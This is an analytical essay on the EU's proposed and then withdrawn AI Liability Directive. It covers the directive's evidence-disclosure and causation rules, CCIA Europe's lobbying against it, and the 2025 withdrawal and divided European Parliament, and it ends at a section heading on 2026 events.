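# CCIA Europe and the EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive

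## What the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022

The AI Liability Directive (AILD) was a draft European Union law meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in September 2022. In January 2025, CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of a technology industry association, joined a call for its withdrawal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025. The European Parliament was divided over the decision. A revised Product Liability Directive now covers part of what the AILD would have covered.

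CCIA Europe's parent body, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), dates from 1972. It describes itself as a not-for-profit trade association, with its main office in Washington and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. Agence Europe's *CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*, a news report of June 2025, describes the companies behind the Brussels office as large and mainly American, and names Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Amazon, Google and Meta were still members in November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists people from Amazon, Apple, Google and the satellite company EchoStar on the parent association's board, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lists CCIA among its trade associations. In March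 2026 CCIA Europe (2026) welcomed the rental platform Airbnb, and in a separate notice CCIA Europe (2026) welcomed Nscale, which builds data centres for AI. Several of these companies sell AI systems or run them on a large scale, so they were among the likely defendants under the Commission's proposed law.

### The problem of proof

European legal systems have two main forms of liability for harm outside a contract. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that someone carelessly or deliberately breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim need not show fault. For example, a person whose phone battery explodes can claim compensation from the manufacturer under product liability law by proving that the battery was defective and that the defect caused damage.

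The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) argues in its explanatory memorandum that AI makes fault-based claims harder to bring, because an AI system stands between what a person did and the harm that followed. If the system is complex, acts with some autonomy and is opaque (the "black box" effect), the victim may be unable to work out who is responsible, or to show that a particular human failing led to a particular output. Finding out may take expensive experts and years of litigation, which will deter some victims from making a claim. The Commission wanted these victims to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

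The Commission also made a commercial argument for common rules. Without them, it expected judges to improvise in AI cases and governments to pass their own fixes, so a company selling AI across the EU would face 27 liability regimes. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion in market value in 2025. Its evidence came from an expert group, outside studies and a public consultation with 233 responses. These sources offer respectable support for a forecast, but they are not a record of victims who sued over AI and lost because they lacked proof.

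The Commission tabled two proposals on the same day because strict and fault-based liability were governed differently. The EU had harmonised the strict liability of manufacturers in 1985, so for strict liability it proposed revising an existing law, the Product Liability Directive. That law covers defective products and compensates certain types of damage, suffered mainly by individuals. Fault-based liability had remained largely a matter for each country. The AILD would have made it easier for people and companies to claim against anyone at fault, including a business that merely used an AI system, for any type of damage that national law compensates.

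The directive proposed to help claimants through access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions, which are facts that a court takes as proved unless the other side disproves them. It did not include strict liability, which the European Parliament had requested in limited form in 2020. The Commission considered combining strict liability for certain risky uses with compulsory insurance, but postponed the question to a review five years after countries had written the directive into national law. It also decided against reversing the burden of proof, which would have required companies to prove from the outset that they were not liable. Businesses had objected to a reversal in the consultation, and the Commission feared that it would discourage innovation.

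### Article 3: access to evidence

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was still a draft in 2022. It requires companies to keep documentation and logs for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the act lists as risky, such as recruitment. It also sets safety duties and fines for breaches, but the Commission's draft gave injured people no right to see the records. Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive would have let them obtain the records through the courts.

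Someone who had not yet sued could ask a court to order disclosure if the company had refused her request for the evidence and she presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could order disclosure from the provider (roughly, the company that developed the system) or the user (the organisation using it). Once a lawsuit was under way, the claimant could also seek documents from a provider or user she was not suing, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get them from the defendant. She could also ask the court to have evidence preserved.

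The order could have covered only what was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. If documents contained trade secrets, the court would have had to weigh the company's interest in secrecy, and could have limited who read them or attended the hearing. The company would also have had a legal remedy against the order.

Under Article 3(5), if a defendant ignored a disclosure order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. If the claimant had asked for records on training data, for instance, the court would presume that the data fell short of the legal standard unless the defendant showed otherwise. The presumption applied only to defendants in a claim for damages. A company would not trigger it by refusing the victim's first request. If a company defied a court order before any lawsuit had begun, judges would have had to rely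 on their ordinary national means of enforcement.

### Article 4: the presumption of a causal link

A fault-based claim over AI has a chain with two links. The defendant's fault has to have led to the system's output (or to its failure to produce one), and the output has to have led to the damage. Article 4 concerned only the first link, the one inside the black box. A court would presume it when three conditions held:

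- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3(5). The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

The first two conditions excluded administrative breaches. A provider that failed to register its system with an authority would have broken the law, but the Commission saw no reason to assume that this had changed what the system did. The presumption would fit a case where someone ran a system outside the area for which it was approved and an accident happened there.

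The proposal counted only certain breaches of the AI Act as fault by the provider of a high-risk system: poor training data; insufficient transparency; a design that prevented effective human oversight; inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity; and failure to correct or recall a faulty system immediately. A claimant could establish a user's fault by showing that the user had disregarded the instructions, failed to monitor or suspend the system, fed it irrelevant data, or breached another duty of care.

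For a high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. This fits awkwardly with Article 3, because a claimant who won disclosure under that article might lose the presumption as a result. The Commission intended the exception to encourage companies to document their systems well and hand over the records, since doing so would give them a better chance of escaping the presumption. For all other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Private individuals using AI for their own purposes were mostly exempt, unless they had materially interfered with how the system operated or had failed to set operating conditions that they were required and able to set.

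Even when the presumption applied, the defendant could rebut it, for example by proving that its breach could not have caused the harm.

### What stayed national

These provisions all concerned proof. National law would still have decided what counts as fault, which kinds of damage are compensated and by how much, how liability is divided among several wrongdoers, and how long a victim has to sue. Member states could have kept or adopted rules more generous to claimants, including strict liability. Because the AILD set only minimum protections for claimants, a company operating in several member states would still have faced different laws in each. This weakens the Commission's argument about legal fragmentation more than its argument about helping victims.

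### A rejected job applicant

Suppose that a retailer buys a recruitment system that scores applications and turns down the low scorers automatically. A woman of 55 with every qualification in the advertisement receives a rejection within minutes. The vendor trained the system on the records of past hires, few of whom were over 50, and it marks older applicants down. She knows none of this. (EU equal-treatment law has its own rules on proof and might give her a separate claim against the retailer. The example concerns an ordinary fault claim.)

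Without the AILD, she must first decide whom to sue under national fault rules. The vendor may be at fault for its training data, or the retailer for how it set up the system. A wrong guess is expensive. Most member states report that the loser typically bears the costs of a lawsuit, according to the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024). If she sues the vendor, she must prove that its data fell below the standard a careful developer would meet, that this lowered her score, and that she did not get the job because of the score. The vendor holds the documents that would settle the first two points. Some national courts might help her with disclosure orders or presumptions of their own, but she cannot count on it.

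Under the AILD she would begin by asking both companies for the relevant records. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure of the training data, citing her qualifications, the speed of the rejection and perhaps similar accounts from other older applicants. Article 3 would apply because recruitment is a high-risk use. If the records revealed the gap in the data, she would sue the vendor, arguing that it had breached the AI Act's data-quality requirements, one of the faults that Article 4 recognised. If she had already sued when the vendor defied a disclosure order, the court would presume the breach.

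The court would next ask whether the data-quality duty was directly intended to prevent this kind of harm. The applicant would have a good argument that it was, since the AILD's definition of a duty of care covered the protection of fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. It is also reasonably likely that data with few older people in it affected an older person's score. The court would then presume that the bad data had produced the low score. The vendor could respond by retraining the system on balanced data and showing that her application still failed, or by arguing that she already had the evidence and expertise to prove the link without the presumption.

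She would still have to prove that the score led to the rejection, which is easy when the system decides alone, and that national law compensates her loss. She might receive little or nothing, depending on the country.

If a recruiter had considered the score before rejecting her, the claim would probably have fallen outside the directive. Recital 15, part of the proposal's preamble, excluded damage that follows from a human assessment where the AI system only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is then no harder to prove than in a case without AI. This is doubtful in recruitment, because a recruiter who relies on a skewed ranking can say that she followed it but may not know why the applicant came near the bottom.

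### A stalled file, 2022 to 2024

A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both adopt it. In the Parliament, the file went to the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI). Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP group who had written the 2020 resolution on strict liability, became rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's position. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an online record of the file, work then stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act. A practical reason to wait was that Article 4 took its list of faults from the AI Act, whose wording was still changing.

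The European Commission's staff circulated a revised text, *AI Liability Directive* (2024), on 24 July 2024. Most of the changes updated references and terms, such as replacing "user" with "deployer", but a few were substantive. A deployer could now be at fault for input data that was not "sufficiently representative", and failing to monitor a system and suspend it where appropriate became a separate ground for fault. In September, a study by the Parliament's research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other software, and turning it into a software liability regulation, which would apply in every EU country without transposition into national law.

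According to a Council of the European Union paper of 25 October 2024, member states' main complaint about Article 4 was that it was complex and relied on unclear concepts. Some also questioned the need for Article 3, arguing that the AI Act's public database would be an adequate way to find the liable company. In response, the presidency, which chairs the Council's meetings, proposed a much shorter Article 4. It removed the list of AI Act breaches, the distinction between high-risk and other systems, the "reasonably likely" test and the exception for claimants who already had enough evidence. A claimant would still have had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage. But once the claimant had established fault, the court would have presumed the link between that fault and the output with almost no further conditions. This would have given victims a stronger presumption than the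 original text did.

The Council's working party was due to discuss the paper on 11 November. When JURI took up the proposal on 5 December 2024, its members disagreed about whether the EU needed to harmonise this area of law. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had settled a position by the end of the year, and the Commission can withdraw a proposal they have not yet adopted.

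## CCIA Europe's case, from 2021 to the welcome of February 2025

Between 2021 and 2023, CCIA Europe argued mostly about the revision of the Product Liability Directive (PLD), the other half of the Commission's package. It mentioned the AILD only in passing and appears never to have published a position paper on it alone. Its first known explicit call for withdrawal dates from 29 January 2025, two weeks before the Commission announced its decision.

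### Before the proposals, 2021 and 2022

The Commission consulted the public on liability for digital products and AI in 2021, before it had drafted either directive, and CCIA (2021) replied in December. CCIA accepted that AI could raise new problems for liability rules, but warned the Commission against reopening a framework that worked well. It argued that the existing PLD already applied to unsafe products with embedded software, and that national law added further protection. It saw no real-world evidence that the rules had kept consumers from winning compensation for damage caused by a digital product.

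CCIA Europe argued that software sold on its own, including AI systems, should not count as a product because strict liability was ill-suited to it. It said strict liability for updates would discourage developers from maintaining their software. It wanted psychological harm to stay outside the Product Liability Directive because companies could not easily predict or measure it. It also wanted claimants to keep the burden of proof, since reversing it could lead to "frivolous and fraudulent claims".

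That last worry is only a limited objection to the AILD, which did not reverse the burden of proof. A claimant with a frivolous case would still have had much to prove. The worry applies better to disclosure of evidence, which a court could have ordered on the basis of a plausible claim.

On 24 August 2022 CCIA Europe and eight other associations wrote to European commissioners Thierry Breton and Didier Reynders. Their letter, available from the Polish employers' group ZPP as *The upcoming revision of the EU liability framework* (2022), supported the aims of legal certainty for companies and trust for consumers, and asked the Commission to keep both directives "balanced and proportionate". CCIA's *9 Associations Call for Balanced Liability Rules for Consumers and Businesses* (2022) lists the main requests: a clear definition of products, no compensation for non-material damage, no strict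 liability for online marketplaces, and no shift in the burden of proof for all AI applications and software. At this stage the associations wanted to shape the AILD, and CCIA Europe's summary contains no objection to the directive itself.

### The statement of 28 September 2022

CCIA Europe responded on the day the Commission published its proposals. CCIA's *Product and AI Liability* (2022) contains two sentences on AI. The first commends the Commission for taking account of progress on the AI Act, which CCIA Europe expected to address many potential problems with harmful AI. The second repeats CCIA Europe's view that AI innovations can reach their potential only if "excessive regulation" does not hold them back. CCIA Europe neither endorsed nor opposed the AILD, and did not discuss its rules on disclosure or causation.

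Accounts of CCIA Europe's position differed. MLex's news summary, *Tech companies welcome AI liability rules, criticize product liability for software*, reported that CCIA had welcomed the AILD. This overstated CCIA Europe's support, since it had praised one feature of the Commission's approach and then added a warning. *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, listed CCIA among the technology groups worried about innovation. The briefing cites a paper on the AILD by another association, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which asked for more safeguards on disclosure and stricter conditions for the presumption, but for CCIA it cites only the September press release.

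CCIA Europe's detailed criticism was all about the PLD. It said it was wrong to treat software as a tangible product, because software "has never done any physical harm in itself". That claim depends on the words "in itself", since software that steers a car can injure people through the car. CCIA Europe also called strict liability the wrong tool for lost data, psychological harm and other non-material damage. It objected to making online marketplaces liable when a victim could identify no other responsible business. In its view, the Commission was responding to "isolated cases".

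### The fight over software, 2023

In June 2023 the Council settled its position on the PLD. CCIA's *EU Product Liability* (2023) called the inclusion of standalone software and AI, and the extension to psychological harm and data loss, "most problematic". It also objected to a "de facto reversal of the burden of proof".

CCIA Europe was friendlier to the Parliament's version. CCIA's *Revised Product Liability Rules Adopted by European Parliament Committees* (2023), published in October, praised MEPs for adding safeguards for businesses and narrowing the new categories of damage. Later that month, CCIA Europe joined seven other associations in a paper on the final negotiations, CCIA's *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023). The associations named the AILD as one of the laws that would regulate AI and asked lawmakers to avoid an "excessively restrictive"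 framework, but they did not ask the Commission to withdraw the AILD.

The same month, Mathilde Adjutor, then CCIA Europe's senior policy manager, told Axios that "even policymakers struggle to make the case for it" (*Next up for AI in the EU*, 2023). Her remark fits the PLD better than the AILD, because she went on to talk about a "big extension of scope" and insurance costs for software companies. But the article quotes her straight after describing the AILD, so the remark might suggest earlier opposition to that directive.

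By November both the Parliament and the Council had accepted software as a product. In CCIA's *Supporting innovation and maintaining liability balance* (2023), CCIA Europe said that removing all standalone software would have been more effective, then turned to limits:

- Companies should pay for lost data only if the loss was irreversible and exceeded €1,000.
- Medical experts should certify psychological harm.
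- A developer's liability should end with the software's intended lifecycle.
- A product's complexity should not be enough to trigger a presumption that it was defective. The claimant should also have to show a substantial likelihood of a defect.
- Courts should protect trade secrets and let defendants request evidence too, because companies might otherwise have to settle weak claims.

The point about settlements is probably also the best objection to Article 3 of the AILD. A company might settle a doubtful claim to avoid disclosing its files, whatever its chances at trial. The safeguards in Article 3 addressed only part of this objection.

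The negotiators reached a deal on the PLD on 14 December. In response, CCIA Europe warned in *Revision of EU Product Liability Rules Leads to Significant Negative Consequences* (2023) that covering all software, including AI, without enough safeguards would deter innovation. It expected more litigation, abusive demands for evidence and higher insurance costs, and thought higher prices and narrower choice would probably outweigh the benefits to consumers. It did not quantify any of these effects. Adjutor said the deal left "a bitter aftertaste", but that negotiators had avoided the worst outcome and the effect on innovation remained to be seen.

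### The joint call for withdrawal

In *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024), published on 5 November by DIGITALEUROPE, another technology association, the group's director-general called the AILD "simply not needed" now that the PLD covered software. CCIA Europe took the same position in public on 29 January 2025, as one of 12 associations behind a joint statement, MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). Besides technology companies, the coalition represented makers of medicines, medical devices and home appliances. Six of its members, including CCIA Europe, had signed the October 2023 paper that treated the AILD as a coming law.

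The coalition began with the evidence, calling the AILD's added value "at best, unclear" and saying in a footnote that the Parliament's research service had confirmed "the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". By the coalition's own account, however, the service's initial appraisal had noted that the Commission's impact assessment was unclear about how the AILD would interact with the PLD and other initiatives. That is a fault in the Commission's analysis, but it does not show that the other laws leave no gap.

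The coalition did not mention the research service's fuller study of September 2024. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, criticised the Commission for exploring too few policy options and for an abridged cost-benefit analysis, particularly of strict liability. But the study proposed a wider law on software liability. According to a summary on the legal blog network LexBlog, the study concluded that the EU still needed the AILD because the PLD did not cover enough. By citing only the earlier appraisal, the coalition gave a misleading picture of the service's work.

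The coalition's basic request for evidence was better supported. The European Commission's own quality-control board had rated the draft impact assessment "positive with reservations" (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2022). In *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (2025), a critique of the withdrawal, Nannini reports that Czechia pointed to the lack of court cases showing a need for the law, and that France said in October 2024 that the proposal "does not seem justified".

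But a shortage of cases could mean either that existing law works or that victims cannot get the evidence they need to sue. The EU had also adopted the PLD despite limited data. Cantarelli and Kramer (2023), who appraised its impact assessment for the research service, noted a "considerable" lack of data but found the assessment satisfactory overall.

The coalition next argued that the EU should first try the revised PLD, which had entered into force on 8 December 2024 and which member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose. This is sensible advice for claims that both laws would have covered. If someone injured by a defective AI product can win without proving fault, an easier fault-based claim adds little. But years of experience with the PLD would reveal little about cases such as a biased recruitment system rejecting a job applicant. Discrimination is one of the gaps the AILD was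 meant to fill, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. The argument also supports a pause better than a withdrawal, although companies could reply that a pending proposal itself creates uncertainty.

The associations also complained that the AILD overlapped with the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and noted that most of this legislation had yet to be implemented. Much of it, however, sets duties for public authorities to enforce. Under the AI Act, as Nannini points out, a person can complain to a market surveillance authority, which is different from suing for damages. The AILD would have used breaches of existing duties as grounds for compensation, without adding safety duties. The GDPR is the coalition's best example because it gives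 victims a right to compensation, but only for breaches of data protection law.

The coalition added, correctly, that many national liability rules already cover AI, but the Commission's complaint was that victims would struggle to prove their cases under those rules. Nannini cites the legal scholar Rimkute, whose argument partly supports the coalition. Rimkute expects the EU principle of effectiveness to influence how courts handle AI claims even without the AILD. This principle stops national rules from making EU rights practically impossible to enforce. Nannini accepts that courts may reach similar results this way, but expects the results to vary by country.

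The coalition's argument about contracts was the least developed. Companies that build, supply and use AI agree on who will bear which risks, and the associations feared that the AILD would disrupt these agreements. Yet the directive concerned claims outside contracts. A vendor and a retailer could still have agreed which of them would ultimately pay for a successful claim, and their agreement would not have bound a victim who never signed it. The worry makes more sense where a company has no contract with a firm further up the supply chain and sues it.

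CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, warns, however, that dominant developers could use contracts to make customers waive their right to recourse. A small company could then end up paying for a fault in a model it did not build.

### Competitiveness and 27 sets of rules

Finally, the coalition argued that the AILD would raise costs and discourage investment in AI. It cited the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, and read the report as showing that companies need a "clear, agile and streamlined legal framework".

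Nannini uses the same report against the withdrawal, because Draghi also identified fragmented regulation as a barrier to growth. Like the Commission in 2022, Nannini warns that companies will face 27 national regimes, and calls it a "fragmentation fallacy" to assume that fewer EU rules always mean less regulatory burden. A large American company can spread the cost of legal advice in every country over much more revenue than a European start-up can. If this is right, fragmentation would harm CCIA Europe's biggest members least.

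Nannini's fragmentation argument is a good reply to the claim that withdrawal simplifies the law, but it proves less than Nannini wants. Withdrawal preserves fragmentation, but the AILD would have reduced it only in part because it set only minimum protections. The argument supports a regulation, which CEPS and Hacker both preferred, better than it supports the AILD.

Nannini's figures come from other areas of law and do not always support the point. Nannini cites a study that found the GDPR reduced company profits by an average of 8.1%. But the GDPR is a single regulation that applies across the EU, so the finding supports an industry group's complaints about regulation at least as well. Nannini also puts the cost of complying with EU digital rules at $430 million a year for each major American technology company, a figure that comes from CCIA.

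It is also unclear whether liability holds innovation back. Nannini cites work by Viscusi and Moore (1993), who found that low to moderate liability costs encouraged product innovation and that very high costs could suppress it. Nobody has shown how high the costs would have been under the AILD. Economic forecasts do not resolve the question either. CEPS quotes a 2020 study for the Parliament which estimated that AI liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy, counting wider benefits such as fewer accidents. The Commission's estimate for 2025 was at most €1.1 billion. Although the two estimates measured different things, they differ by a factor of more than 400, so neither is a firm basis for policy.

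### Opposing the software rules, then relying on them

In 2023 CCIA Europe opposed extending the PLD to standalone software and AI. In 2025 it signed a statement that used this extension as a reason to drop the AILD. The two positions can be consistent, although the change looks opportunistic. CCIA Europe had first wanted to leave the law unchanged. Once it had lost that argument, it could reasonably prefer one new liability law to two. A law can be expensive for companies and still protect victims well enough to make a second one unnecessary. Adjutor's remark in December 2023 that the effects remained to be seen also fits the later request to test the PLD first.

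CCIA Europe's opposition to the AILD is harder to reconcile with its arguments for limiting the PLD. In 2022 it argued that strict liability was the wrong tool for non-material harm. In November 2023 it defended a narrow rule on lost data partly on the ground that consumers could still claim under "other liability regimes" or the GDPR. Fault-based liability is one of those regimes, and the AILD was meant to make it easier to use against AI. CCIA Europe then opposed the AILD, although it would have helped some victims bring the fault-based claims that CCIA Europe had pointed them towards.

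CCIA Europe could answer that national fault rules already work well enough, which was its position in 2021, before the PLD covered standalone software. But if there was no gap in 2021, the revised PLD cannot have closed one. The extension to software matters mainly as an argument to people who did see a gap, and they would need to know whether the PLD covers the harms that worried them.

### The welcome of 12 February 2025

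The Commission's work programme for 2025 listed the AILD for withdrawal. The next day, CCIA Europe welcomed the decision in *Tech Welcomes Red Tape Cutting Efforts by EU Commission* (2025), along with the withdrawal of the ePrivacy Regulation, a 2017 proposal on privacy in electronic communications. It called the end of the AILD "a positive and welcome development" that reflected concerns among industry, several member states and members of the European Parliament. Several member states did have reservations. Besides France and Czechia, Nannini names Belgium and Austria.

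CCIA Europe spent much of the press release complaining about the rest of the programme. It counted at least 14 digital measures among 45 new initiatives, or about 30%, on top of more than 70 existing laws for the sector. Its head, Daniel Friedlaender, called the process "haphazard" and said that withdrawing legislation regularly "should become normal".

He did, however, criticise the Commission for dropping a proposed law on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to meet a technical standard. He also regretted that lawmakers had weakened a proposal to open up financial data, and CCIA Europe blamed this on intense lobbying by banks and insurers. CCIA Europe saw both measures as good for competition or innovation, so it objected to particular rules and not to EU legislation in general.

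CCIA Europe asked the Commission to base future technology laws on evidence of "real-world issues" and not on "theoretical risks", much as CCIA Europe had in 2021. The Commission, however, said it was withdrawing the AILD because it saw no prospect of agreement.

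## The withdrawal and the divided European Parliament, 2025 to 2026

The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February 2025. The annexes, available on the Austrian parliament's website as the European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), list 37 proposals for withdrawal within six months. The Commission's reason for withdrawing the AILD was "no foreseeable agreement", and it said it would consider a new proposal or another approach.

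The Commission explained this withdrawal in less detail than those of some older files on the list, for which it noted that talks had stopped in 2019 or that nothing had moved since 2011. The AILD was less than two and a half years old, and the Commission did not say who disagreed about what. It used the same wording for the proposed law on standard-essential patents.

Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said that some proposals had been stuck for years and that he seriously doubted they would progress in 2025. But according to *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025), he also called the list an invitation to debate. The Commission might keep a file if the Parliament and the Council promised to do extensive work on it.

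### Why the Commission dropped the proposal

The Commission had reason to be pessimistic about the Council. Governments had held only preliminary talks, and several had questioned the need for the directive. In *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Sasdelli, an adviser at the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a general lack of interest among governments from the start. In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela still blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

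But the Council was not deadlocked. Poland, which chaired it in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing the work, according to the Parliament's online record of the file. Voss, the Parliament's rapporteur, had just begun consulting industry. He planned a draft report for June 2025 and a plenary vote for February 2026. Nobody had scheduled an agreement for 2025, so the lack of one was weak evidence that the two sides could not agree.

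The drive to simplify EU law helps to explain the timing. The Commission's staff had updated the AILD as recently as July 2024. A new Commission took office that December and made cutting red tape a priority. Henna Virkkunen, its commissioner for technology, told the Financial Times that the Commission was scrapping the AILD to boost competitiveness by reducing bureaucracy, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, a repost of a news article. This differs from the reason in the annex, but the two are compatible, because a Commission looking for laws to cut would naturally start with those that governments did not want.

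In the same interview, Virkkunen denied that the Trump administration had pushed the EU into the decision. The suspicion arose because US Vice President JD Vance had criticised the EU's digital rules at an AI summit in Paris that week, as IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported. His speech probably did not cause the withdrawal, since the Commission must have started work on a list of 37 withdrawals before he gave it. Earlier American pressure may have mattered, but the evidence is circumstantial.

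Voss, who knew the file well, told IAPP that pressure from lobbyists probably explained the "sudden U-turn", and that large technology companies were terrified of having to answer for harm their systems cause. He presented this as an inference and did not cite a particular meeting or document.

### What is known about CCIA Europe's influence

The timing is consistent with Voss's suspicion. CCIA Europe and 11 other associations called for withdrawal on 29 January, and the Commission announced it two weeks later. Industry's arguments had also reached the Parliament. On 28 January Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, told the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) that many stakeholders wanted the proposal withdrawn because they knew of no case that existing law failed to cover. Her remarks, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*,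 do not identify the stakeholders.

However, governments had raised similar objections in October 2024, before CCIA Europe publicly asked for withdrawal. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to keep the patent proposal, but the Commission withdrew it too. If CCIA Europe's opinion had been decisive, the Commission would probably have kept that proposal.

It is not known whether CCIA Europe lobbied the Commission privately about the AILD in those weeks, or whether officials gave the joint statement any weight. Based on the public evidence, I think the coalition made it easier for the Commission to defend a decision it already found attractive. That is a much smaller role than Voss assigned to the industry.

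### Supporters and opponents in the Parliament

The Parliament never voted on the AILD in plenary, and the disagreement ran through political groups as well as between them.

Voss, a member of the centre-right EPP, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He argued that it would leave European start-ups facing 27 national systems and create a "Wild West" that benefited only large technology companies. He also rejected the complaint that the AILD duplicated the AI Act. The AI Act tries to prevent harm, while the AILD would have applied only after harm had occurred. In January, however, he had told IMCO that he would consider dropping the proposal if it could not add value for businesses, consumers or member states.

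Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wanted common rules so that consumers across Europe would know their rights when AI harmed them. He also worried about the direction of EU policy on AI, and saw pressure from "global allies" as well as industry. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the proposal was "not to bully companies" but to protect small businesses and individuals. This was only partly true for small businesses, which could have been defendants as well as claimants.

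Kroet's *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* includes their statements alongside the opposing view of Andreas Schwab, a German member of Voss's group. Schwab wanted to see how the AI Act worked and return to liability in two years. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the right-wing ECR group who was drafting IMCO's opinion, preferred to wait for the effects of the revised PLD and thought another law would harm business. Hahn went further and called the AILD "profoundly unnecessary", arguing that product liability and national fault rules gave consumers enough ways to sue.

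Schwab's proposal to wait is the least convincing of these. Two years of experience with the AI Act would show whether regulators can enforce its safety rules, but would reveal little about whether injured people can win damages. Hahn's argument is better because it at least concerns compensation. Peter Craddock, a lawyer interviewed by IAPP, partly supported it, saying that victims of AI discrimination could still use national law and that differences between countries did not usually lead to very different outcomes. But he did not address the difficulty of getting evidence.

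### From IMCO's February vote to the refusal to sue

IMCO discussed the withdrawal on 18 February 2025. An official from the Commission's justice department told members that the main reason was the difficulty of the file. The committee still voted to keep working on the directive.

Euronews overstated this by presenting it as a rejection of the Commission's decision. Złotowski remained in charge of the opinion, and he welcomed the withdrawal at the same meeting, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. IMCO kept the file open by continuing, but it also let opponents put their objections to a vote.

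On 7 April, civil society groups asked the Commission to start preparing new liability rules. In their letter, CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025), they conceded that the AILD could be improved but argued that its withdrawal left legal gaps. Two days later, Virkkunen told JURI, the committee in charge of the file, that the AILD would not have produced uniform rules because member states implement directives differently, and that she preferred regulations. She also wanted to implement the AI Act fully before proposing anything new (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*).

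Virkkunen's objection to directives was a reason to turn the proposal into a regulation, as the Parliament's research service had recommended, but it does not explain why the EU should have no specific law on fault-based AI claims. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said he was "very puzzled" by the Commission's reasons and that it should have consulted the Parliament and the Council. Agence Europe titled its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*.

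According to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect*, Voss and Benifei then wrote to von der Leyen and two commissioners, proposing to update the AILD as part of the Commission's digital simplification package due at the end of the year. In an opinion article of 25 April, *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025), Lagodinsky shared the Commission's aim of cutting red tape, but thought that scrapping the AILD would cause the damage to innovation and investment that the Commission wanted to avoid.

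On 20 May, IMCO adopted an opinion rejecting the proposal outright, by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The opinion, which did not bind JURI, called on it to propose rejection too. One committee's vote cannot show how the whole Parliament would have voted, but the majority of more than two to one made the Commission's forecast look more plausible than it had in February.

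The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025), on 6 October. JURI had planned to vote on the AILD in January 2026, so the proposal was withdrawn before the committee could vote.

Five of the 37 entries on the February list are missing from the October notice, so listed proposals were not always withdrawn. One of the five is a 2008 proposal on equal treatment, which the Commission had called blocked and unlikely to progress in February. A joint request from the Parliament and the Council might have saved the AILD, but the Parliament was too divided to agree to one.

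The Parliament's remaining option was to sue, and in late November 2025 it voted by 334 to 294, with 11 abstentions, to challenge the withdrawal of the patent proposal before the EU's Court of Justice. Marion Walsmann, the EPP member who drafted the request, wanted the court to clarify whether the Commission may withdraw a law that the Parliament and the Council are still discussing (Genovese, in *European Parliament to take Commission to court over technology patents*). The same question arose for the AILD, which the Commission had withdrawn on the same day and for the same stated reason.

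On 3 December, however, JURI voted overwhelmingly not to sue over the AILD. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributes the result mainly to solid opposition from the centre-right. Progressive members gave up the challenge to avoid harming another lawsuit, presumably the one over patents, so fewer members agreed with the withdrawal than the vote suggests. Bertuzzi thought the vote had probably ended the proposal for good.

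### The break-ins of 2026 and the new calls for liability rules

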